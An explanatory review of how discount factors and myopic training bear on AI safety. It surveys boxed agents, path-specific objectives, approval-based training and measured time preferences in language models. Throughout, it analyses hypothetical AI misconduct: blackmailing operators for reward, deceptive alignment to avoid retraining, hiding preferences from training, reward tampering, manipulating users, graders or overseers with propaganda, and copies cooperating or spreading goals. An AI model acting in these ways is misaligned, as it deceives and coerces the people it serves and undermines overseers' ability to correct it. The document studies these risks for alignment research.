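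The box does not make the agent honest. An agent asked to solve a problem has a reason to give a convincing answer, which will be correct only as far as the operator can check. Cohen and colleagues consider this failure manageable because the operator could use the next episode to ask for the best argument against the answer, and the agent would have no stake in defending its earlier work. This is an advantage of separate episodes, but an operator who acts on a wrong medical recommendation before checking it could still do harm outside the box.

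They also consider blackmail, in which the agent might threaten damage outside the room unless it gets a high reward. The agent would not care whether the threat was later carried out. They reply that the operator could make the threat empty by doing nothing after leaving the room. This works only if the operator recognises the threat and has not already unknowingly agreed to act for the agent.

### Removing the incentive to use one channel

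A recommender or a workplace assistant can't do its job in a sealed room. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a method that neither shortens the agent's horizon nor cuts it off from the world. The designer identifies a "delicate state", a part of the environment that is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as a person's political beliefs. Training then removes the agent's incentive to gain reward by changing it.

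To do this, the designer first chooses a default course of events. It can come from a trusted policy, from a rule for how the delicate state normally changes, or from holding that state fixed. The designer then scores each action as if the delicate state had followed the default, while everything else responds to the action as usual. In the recommender example, the later gain of 0.2 per step no longer counts, because it requires the user to have become more dependent. The sacrifice of 1 still counts, so the scheme is worth −1 at every γ.

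Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path brings a reward of 1. A short path brings 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can push them into a river, which brings a reward of 0 at that step. An ordinary agent pushes the person and then takes the short path. This has a higher discounted return than the long path at any γ above 0.1, so a designer relying on discounting would have to make the agent extremely short-sighted to prevent it. An agent trained with the person's position held fixed takes the long path, because in its objective the short path stays blocked. It takes the short path if the person falls into the river for some other reason.

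They also tested the method in the simulated news service of Krueger and colleagues, treating readers' interests as delicate and their loyalty as acceptable to influence. All three kinds of default reduced the drift in interests, with little loss of accuracy and no appreciable effect on loyalty. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it by making the recommender more accurate.

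Drift continued under every method, and even random recommendations caused some. Accurate recommendations change these readers whether or not the recommender has an incentive to change them. The method is safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that influence without that incentive is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues do not know how to prove that a state is stable. They give the example of a user for whom the most interesting content happens to be radicalising.

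Beyond a single step, the designer also cannot determine from experiments alone how much of an action's effect passes through the delicate state. Doing so takes a simulator or further assumptions about cause and effect, and the designer has to know in advance which channels an agent might exploit. A low discount factor requires none of this, and it weakens the incentive even for slow schemes that nobody has thought of.

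### Useful investments that a low discount factor excludes

A low γ also weakens the incentive for useful actions whose benefits come later. For example, an assistant might interrupt a user with a clarifying question, which lowers its reward by 1 immediately but saves 0.2 in corrections at every later step. These are the same rewards as in the recommender example, so the break-even discount factor is again 0.83. The assistant does best to both ask the question and manipulate the user at γ = 0.9, and to do neither at γ = 0.5. Because γ acts only on the size and timing of rewards, no value of γ can discourage the manipulation without also discouraging the question.

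A low γ can separate them if the useful investment brings its gain sooner. In the table, only the delay varies, while the cost and gain per step stay the same.

| Question starts to save effort after | Manipulation starts to bring reward after | Values of γ that allow only the question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 steps | 0.833 to 0.916 |
| 1 step | 1 step | none |
| 10 steps | 1 step | none |

Whether a low discount factor is worthwhile depends on whether harmful schemes are generally slower than useful ones. Patiently tutoring a user might take as many months as making them dependent. A designer can also have an overseer reward actions that seem good for the long term, as in MONA, or use a path-specific objective that counts gains from better information and ignores gains from dependence. Both options need someone to distinguish good long-term plans from bad ones.

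An experiment in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) shows how discounting can suppress the search for information. It compares a planner whose objective includes only reward with one whose objective also includes reducing uncertainty. In two tasks that require several observations, the planners behaved identically at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99, the second planner's success rate was higher by 7 percentage points in a diagnosis task and by 22 in a choice between uncertain options. In a simpler task with only one kind of observation, both succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time at every γ tested. The loss from discounting therefore depends on the task. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* points out that some tasks need a longer horizon than any fixed γ provides.

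### When a shorter planning horizon improves performance

A lower discount factor can improve long-run results when the agent's model of the world is inaccurate. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguish the γ an agent uses for planning from the γₑ the designer uses to evaluate its results. An agent that plans far ahead with a model built from little data may choose a policy that exploits errors in the model. Jiang and colleagues compare this with overfitting, in which a statistical model fits chance patterns in its data.

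They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the reward lost by planning with γ is at most

[1/(1−γₑ) − 1/(1−γ)] × R + [2R/(1−γ)²] × √(ln(2SAN/δ)/(2n))

Here R is the largest possible reward per step, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and n is the number of observations of each action in each state. N is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ if the environment's dynamics were unknown. The left-hand term is the loss from being too short-sighted, which shrinks as γ rises towards γₑ. The right-hand term is the loss from errors in the model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data.

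With γₑ = 0.99 and R = 1, raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the left-hand term from 98 to 90. It multiplies the right-hand term by at least 25, because 1/(1−γ)² rises from 4 to 100 and N, the number of candidate policies, cannot fall. At γ = 0, N is 1 if no rewards are tied, since the agent takes the highest immediate reward. For a problem with ten states and two actions, N reaches at least 256 when γ is high enough, unless every state offers the same best reward. The bound correctly predicts the direction of the effect, but it is too loose to give the best γ for a particular problem.

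Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems of that size, judging performance at γₑ = 0.99. The agents built their models from five to 50 short runs of random actions. On average, the best planning γ was between 0.4 and 0.65, and it rose with the amount of data. In a separate test, a program planned by simulating possible futures with an accurate simulator. It did best at an intermediate planning depth, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations.

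Recent work with learned models is consistent with this. In *HaM-World* (2026), the best horizon on four control tasks was between six and 14 steps. Extending the horizon to 20 steps reduced performance on three of the tasks by 9 to 86 per cent, compared with the planner's normal setting. Looking further ahead gives the planner more information about consequences, but its prediction errors accumulate.

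A short horizon therefore does little harm to performance, and may even improve it, while an agent predicts poorly. With an accurate model, planning less far ahead can only match or reduce long-run performance. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari find that how large this loss can be depends on features of the rewards and of how the environment changes. Better prediction also makes slow manipulation more feasible, so the protection a low γ provides becomes more important as the performance lost by using it grows.

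The usual way of choosing γ would then remove the protection. Jiang and colleagues recommend testing several values on data held back from planning and keeping the one with the highest estimated long-run reward. In their experiments, this did almost as well as the best fixed γ for each amount of data. But the tuning itself optimises for long-run reward. If manipulation raises that reward, the tuning will favour values of γ high enough to allow it once the model is accurate enough for the agent to plan it. A designer who wants a low γ for safety has to set γ separately and accept the lost performance.

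## A short-sighted training objective and the goals a model learns

The discount factor γ is part of the formula that scores a model during training. It affects which behaviour training reinforces, but it need not describe what the trained model aims at. A company could train an assistant with γ = 0 and still get one that plans for next month, if the habit of planning also produces good answers today. Many different goals can earn the same reward, so myopic training (an objective that ignores later rewards) does not guarantee a myopic policy (learned behaviour that does not aim at later results).

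*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a well-known example in which an agent earned reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Both behaviors earn the same reward until someone moves the coin. Similarly, training on one-day tasks rewards a model equally whether its goal is good results today or good results indefinitely, unless some tasks make the two goals conflict.

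A trained agent may not care about reward. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay about training methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it would reliably rather get reward without finishing the task than finish the task without reward. An agent that earned reward for eating pizza and came to want pizza would not meet this definition. The discount factor γ used in its training would not determine how long it would wait for a pizza.

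*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes three kinds of motivation that could each produce the behaviour training favours most. A fitness-seeker wants influence over how the AI behaves once it is in use, or something that leads closely to it. A schemer wants something it could achieve with that influence. A "kludge" is a mixture of other motives that happens to produce the same behaviour. A designer cannot infer from setting the discount factor γ to 0 which of these motivations training has produced.

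### The button example

*Open Problems with Myopia* describes a hypothetical agent that can press a button for a reward of +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. Ordinary training gives later episodes no weight, even if γ is 1 within an episode, so its objective favours pressing. An agent that gave the next episode a weight w would value pressing at 1 − 10w, so it would refrain if w exceeded 0.1.

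Pressing the button is the safe choice in this example. Refraining represents deceptive alignment, in which a model with unwanted goals behaves well during training so that training does not change it, then pursues those goals later. Both give up something now for a larger gain later. An agent that cares only about the current episode should therefore press the button, but the essay describes several cases in which it might not.

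An agent that counts only its own current reward may still avoid an action that lowers later rewards if it is unsure of the date. Suppose that pressing earns a reward of 1 now but reduces the reward of every agent after step 1,000 by 10. An agent that thinks it has a probability q of being past that step values pressing at 1 − 10q, and refrains if q is above 10 per cent. Likewise, a model that can't tell training from use might behave deceptively in training because it thinks it may already be in the situation where it would gain from deception.

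A prisoner's dilemma between two short-sighted players, Alice and Bob, has a similar result. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the other −1. Suppose the game has a 50 per cent chance of swapping their actions. If they choose differently, each then expects 0.5, the average of 2 and −1. Cooperation is better for Alice whatever Bob does, since she expects 1 instead of 0.5 if he cooperates, and 0.5 instead of −1 if he defects.

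The essay suggests that an agent like Boxed Myopic AI, which plans with only its most probable model of the world, might avoid this kind of uncertainty. But a commenter points out that this does not help if, in the most probable model, the agent is in a simulation.

The outcome also depends on the agent's goal. An agent could care only about the present and have the goal "do not press the button". For any sequence of actions, some short-sighted goal would produce it, so myopia alone never establishes that an agent is safe. According to the essay, such odd goals are unlikely in practice because they seem more complicated than most reasonable training objectives and training would have no gradual path towards them.

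### Time-slices that reason alike

The agent in one episode is a time-slice of the longer-running system. It can't make a deal with the previous time-slice, but it may reason as if it had, because both run nearly the same program. If it presses the button, it should expect that the previous one pressed too, which leaves it with 1 − 10 = −9, and if it refrains, it should expect that the previous one also refrained, which leaves it with 0. This reasoning, called superrationality, can lead an agent that cares only about its own episode to act as if it cared about the next one.

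Refraining can look better even when the choices of the current and previous time-slices don't match perfectly. If the previous time-slice is more likely to have pressed when the current one presses than when it refrains, refraining looks better once the difference between those two probabilities is above 0.1. The Q-learning agents in Krueger and colleagues' game made a similar comparison by mistake, whereas a superrational agent would make it deliberately.

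Such cooperation matters only if the agent wants reward, knows that it had predecessors, and treats its own choice as evidence about theirs. An agent that follows causal decision theory, which considers only what a choice causes, will press the button because it cannot change what its predecessor did. The actions of one time-slice must also affect the reward of another, which a sealed episode largely prevents.

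Training also works against this cooperation. For any given past, a time-slice that presses earns 1 more in its own episode, so training reinforces pressing. *Non-myopia stories* accepts this but notes two exceptions: training can't correct the model once training has ended, and it would reinforce cooperation if cooperating also raised the current reward. A later commenter on the button essay likewise expects policy-gradient training to favour defection, except where an outer loop selects among whole policies. The commenter argues from how the algorithms work and reports no experiment on reasoning agents.

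*Open Problems with Myopia* describes another puzzle, in which an agent's existence depends on its choice. One button gives the agent a reward of +1 and ends the environment. Another gives it −1 but gives +10 to the agent in the previous episode. The first button seems better. But if the earlier agent simulated its successor to decide whether to let it exist, only a successor that would press the second button would exist. An agent that accepted this reasoning would defer to its predecessor, although doing so brings it no reward.

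The essay's proposed remedy is a "dumb decision theory", under which the agent would always defect against its copies, break deals of this kind, never doubt which step it was at, refuse to pay for its own existence and never turn itself into a different sort of agent. Causal decision theory meets most of these requirements but not the last, because an agent that expects to face many such problems would earn more by changing itself into one that cooperates. One commenter thinks that giving an AI such precise beliefs about itself would be about as hard as aligning it.

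Ordinary trade could also lead a short-sighted AI to work towards future outcomes. The running example in *Non-myopia stories* is an AI that earns reward each day for the stamps it collects that day. Someone could offer it stamps today if it credibly arranges a payment for tomorrow, and it would then work towards that payment without caring about tomorrow. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that AIs with modest aims may be easy to satisfy, so people or other AIs could recruit them. Trade is a more practical worry than cooperation among time-slices, since it requires only a trading partner and a way to check that the AI has kept its side of the deal.

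### Ngo's case against myopic training

Richard Ngo, whose objections *Non-myopia stories* draws on, doubts that the benefits of myopic training outweigh its drawbacks. He considers agents trained at γ = 0 on an overseer's approval of each action, the kind of objective MONA later used. His case has four parts.

Ngo thinks that judging actions by their expected results is much harder than rewarding results. AlphaGo's reward was simple because a program could check who had won. An overseer training it by approval would have had to understand the advantages of each move, and Ngo thinks this would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades. If an agent sends an email, an ordinary trainer can wait for the reply, but an overseer at γ = 0 has to judge the email immediately.

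Defenders of approval reply that someone has to forecast the results anyway when they take decades. They also expect AI help to make overseers more capable than the agent. Ngo agrees that very long plans require forecasts, but expects the consequences will often be clear within minutes, so a trainer can wait for them.

Ngo also argues that myopic training does not prevent long-term planning. If the approval reflects an action's long-run value, an agent can earn more of it by working out that value, which may require planning far ahead. Conversely, every approval function M matches some reward function for a patient agent:

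R = M(this action) − γ × (highest M available at the next step)

If the best action always receives an approval of 5 and γ is 0.9, the matching reward is 5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.5 per step. A patient agent that receives 0.5 at every step has a return of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, the same as the approval. Ngo concludes that setting γ to 0 does not inherently change whether an agent behaves dangerously.

The formula is correct, but a matching reward function exists for any behaviour, including harmless or random behaviour, so its existence does not show that approved actions are dangerous. The safety case depends on which mistakes designers are likely to make. In one boat-racing game, an agent got high reward by driving in circles. A person watching would not have approved every turn. A small error in a reward can therefore make a harmful plan score highest, while under approval each step of that plan has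 to look acceptable.

Ngo concedes that the horizon can matter for tampering. If agents could raise their own reward at certain steps, a patient agent would learn to seek out those steps, while one with γ = 0 would not do so systematically. But Ngo thinks an agent is very unlikely to discover by chance how to alter its training code. It would have to understand what it was doing and want to do it. Ngo therefore thinks designers should prevent that intention from forming, and doubts that a short horizon would help much.

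The remaining argument is that an agent's plans can manipulate an overseer who predicts them in detail. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the book, reads the predicted propaganda and is persuaded by it. An overseer who cannot predict the book in such detail avoids the propaganda, but cannot reward plans that depend on those details. Ngo thinks useful engineering, such as choosing the right bolts for a rocket months in advance, requires even more precise predictions than persuasion does.

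*Open Problems with Myopia* discusses the same trade-off. Giving the overseer less information about an action makes manipulation harder, but it also restricts the agent to actions whose benefits are easy to explain. Another reply is to train the agent to copy what the overseer would have done. Persuasive text would then earn no reward unless the overseer would have written it. Ngo finds this reasonable but doubts such training would be competitive.

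The loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues gives some evidence on both sides. Forecasts were good enough to train a useful agent without bringing back the hidden use of nationality, but approval based on outcomes did bring it back, as Ngo's argument would predict. The task had only two steps, and an overseer would find it much harder to evaluate the steps towards building a rocket. For tasks like that, Ngo's preference for adding some short-sighted supervision to mostly far-sighted training remains a reasonable alternative.

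### How a model could acquire long-term goals

*Non-myopia stories* also describes imitation as a route to long-term goals. A language model first learns to predict text written by people, many of whom were pursuing plans that took years. A capable model asked how Elon Musk would run a business might simulate someone who cares about the distant future. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, show that a model can leave its usual role. Imitation would produce a lasting long-term goal only if the model kept up the character and acted on the character's aims, not just described them, and if later training left this tendency in place.

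A model might also learn a long-term goal because it is simpler. "Maximize stamps indefinitely" does not specify a deadline, whereas "maximize stamps until 11:59 pm today" does. If training favours simple goals, the stamp collector may learn the goal without the deadline. But the two goals have to produce nearly the same behaviour during training. If the collector gives up ten stamps today to gain 20 tomorrow, its reward today falls by ten and training discourages the choice. The long-term goal therefore persists only if such opportunities are rare, or if the agent recognises training and hides its preference. A goal that takes fewer words in English also may not be simpler for a neural network.

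Training could also lengthen the horizon because this raises today's reward. Suppose the collector has come to want only blue stamps and collects 60 a day, although it could collect 100 of all colours. If it begins to care about blue stamps in the distant future, it may collect every colour for now to avoid further correction. Its reward then rises from 60 to 100, so training reinforces the longer horizon. For this to happen, the model must understand how training would change it and expect a later chance to pursue blue stamps. It must also be easier for training to lengthen the model's horizon than to correct its preference for blue.

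Long-term aims could also appear after training, and a low γ during training would not prevent this. Redwood Research suggests that an AI with short-term aims might develop more ambitious ones once deployed, either because someone gives it an ambitious task or because seeking reward no longer makes sense and it reflects on what to do instead. If copies of the AI share memory or context, an ambitious goal that arises only once might spread to the others.

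One commenter on *Non-myopia stories* considers a bias towards simple long-term goals the most likely route to non-myopia and cooperation between time-slices the least likely. This ranking seems plausible but is only a judgement. The essayist knew of no demonstration of non-myopia without an outer loop until another commenter pointed out Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning agents. However, those agents had not learned a long-term goal.

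### The discount factor in language-model training

Most current training of language models does not use a low discount factor (γ). *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), finds that nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1 and that few researchers explore other values. In the basic set-up, each step is one token (a word or part of a word), and the model receives a single reward after the last one. For an answer of T tokens, that reward has a weight of γ^(T−1) at the first token, which is about 0.00004 when γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000.

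*Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore considers γ below 1 impractical for language models, since it suppresses the signal that an answer is correct. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) gives a related reason for the usual choice of γ = 1, which is that it avoids penalising long answers relative to short ones.

Some researchers want such a penalty. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) proposes discounting to make models weigh extra computation against extra certainty. It describes a reasoning model that wrote up to 13 solutions to a simple problem before answering. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested the idea on school mathematics problems with a small model, Qwen3 1.7B. Lower values of γ reliably shortened its answers but could reduce accuracy.

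In *GEM* (2025), another small model had to guess a number between 1 and 50, and was told after each guess whether the target was higher or lower. With a lower γ, it finished in fewer turns and moved towards binary search, which halves the remaining range each time. Discounting made the agent faster here without making it short-sighted, because no early reward competed with the final one. The agent could best increase its discounted reward by finding the number sooner.

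The same arithmetic applies to manipulation when the only reward comes at the end. Suppose an agent has a 50 per cent chance of success if it works honestly, and a 90 per cent chance if it spends five more turns influencing the person who grades it. Manipulation has the higher discounted reward when 0.9γ⁵ is above 0.5, or when γ is above about 0.89. If manipulation takes no extra turns, it has the higher discounted reward at every positive γ. A low γ therefore discourages only manipulation that lengthens the task.

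Discounting can still damage reasoning. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) trained a model with a separate discount factor for each kind of reward. A low γ worked well for a repetition penalty because it tied the penalty to the words that caused it. But with a lower γ for correct answers, the model quickly gave up on approaches that did not seem to lead to an answer at once. This is closer to a myopic policy, although the model gave up steps of reasoning rather than plans to influence anyone.

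Some training methods have another setting, λ, that is easy to confuse with a discount factor. A λ below 1 affects how the model learns about later reward, but not how much that reward counts in the objective. The final reward's direct contribution shrinks by a factor of λ for each token it passes back through, so at λ = 0.95, less than 1 per cent is left 100 tokens before the end of an answer. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) recommends λ = 1 for training the part of the system that predicts reward.

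When γ is 1, the horizon is the end of the episode. For a single answer, the episode ends when the model produces an end-of-sequence token or reaches a maximum length. For an agent that uses tools, it typically ends at a limit on turns. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) gives its agents at most T turns and scores the result at the end. With a fixed cutoff like this, the objective can reward a slow scheme that succeeds before the task ends, but not one that succeeds the following week.

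### Planning inside a single step

Researchers often count an agent's complete turn as one step. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) defines an action as one complete response and applies the discount factor once per turn. In *SAPO* (2026), a response consists of reasoning followed by a command, and only the command reaches the environment.

In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) show that discounting per token and discounting per turn give the same return when γ is 1. The choice matters a great deal when γ is lower. Their search agent took about eight turns per task. With γ = 0.9 per turn, the final reward would have 48 per cent of its weight at the first of eight turns. If each turn had 1,000 tokens and γ were 0.9 per token, it would have almost no weight there.

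Setting γ = 0 per turn does not limit the reasoning within a turn. The agent can write thousands of words, compare plans that would take months and then issue one command. The reward for that command reinforces all the reasoning that led to it. If planning ahead helps the agent choose commands that earn more immediate reward, training at γ = 0 will strengthen its ability to plan ahead. Training will not directly reward the agent for carrying out the plan later, but a model that had acquired a long-term goal in some other way would have the planning skill to pursue it.

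An agent can also do a lot with a single command, such as starting a program that sends messages for days after the turn has ended. An overseer who reads the model's reasoning might notice a plan that the command alone does not reveal, if the written reasoning reflects what the model is actually doing.

### Measured time preferences

Researchers can also ask a model to choose between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, using a standard questionnaire of 27 choices. Psychologists usually summarise people's answers with a hyperbolic formula, in which a payment of A after t days is worth

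A/(1 + kt)

A higher discount rate, k, means more impatience. The models had values of k below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people, and discounted the future three to eight times less steeply. At the human rate, $100 in 100 days is worth about $43 today. At the models' rates, it is worth between $70 and $86.

The preference changed with context. Writing out its reasoning made a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) more impatient, but made one with 8 billion more patient. In another test, the smaller model chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, which only the smaller sum could meet, the model still chose the larger sum about half the time, and its answers depended mainly on the order of the options. Of 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones chose a payment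 that could arrive in time in at least 95 per cent of cases.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues then used a technique called steering to change the smaller model's preference, adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity while it answered. At the best setting, this raised the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one about 3.4-fold. Stronger steering made the text worse. The researchers could read the preference most accurately at layer 26 of the network, but steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, so the best layer for detecting a preference may not be the best for controlling it. They describe the steering evidence as suggestive.

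In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found such choices less consistent. They offered models choices such as $11 today or $25 in seven days, varying the amounts and using delays of up to 180 days. A consistent discounter should require a larger premium for a longer wait. Most models, including several that reasoned before answering, did not show this pattern. For Qwen3-4B, the fitted premium even fell as the delay grew. Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception, but its required premium changed when the researchers switched off its reasoning.

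These results make the figure of three to eight hard to interpret. Fitting a formula to a model's answers always yields a value of k, even if the answers do not follow the formula. Rios-Sialer and colleagues say it is an open question whether the hyperbolic formula fits language models. The two studies used different questions and different versions of the 4-billion-parameter model, so they do not directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that small models have no single discount factor that a designer could measure with a questionnaire.

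Even consistent answers would reveal little about planning. The model does not receive the money, and its answer may reflect advice in its training data or a calculation of which sum is larger. The questions also give delays in days, while γ in training applies per token or turn. A weak preference for early payments is therefore not evidence that a model has learned γ = 1 from its training.

Steering also shifted the model's open-ended writing from urgent problems towards long-term strategy, so the writing and the multiple-choice answers may have a common internal cause. But Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave multi-turn tasks, where slow manipulation would happen, to future work.

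A more informative experiment would put a model in such a task and let it give up some score early to gain more later. Researchers could vary the sacrifice, the delay and whether the gain came within the same episode to find the point at which the model stops giving up early score. Repeating this with models trained at different values of γ would test whether the training horizon carries over to behaviour. Researchers would also need to test the model's beliefs. Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking by giving models contrasting beliefs, and a similar method could give otherwise identical models different beliefs about when a reward will arrive.
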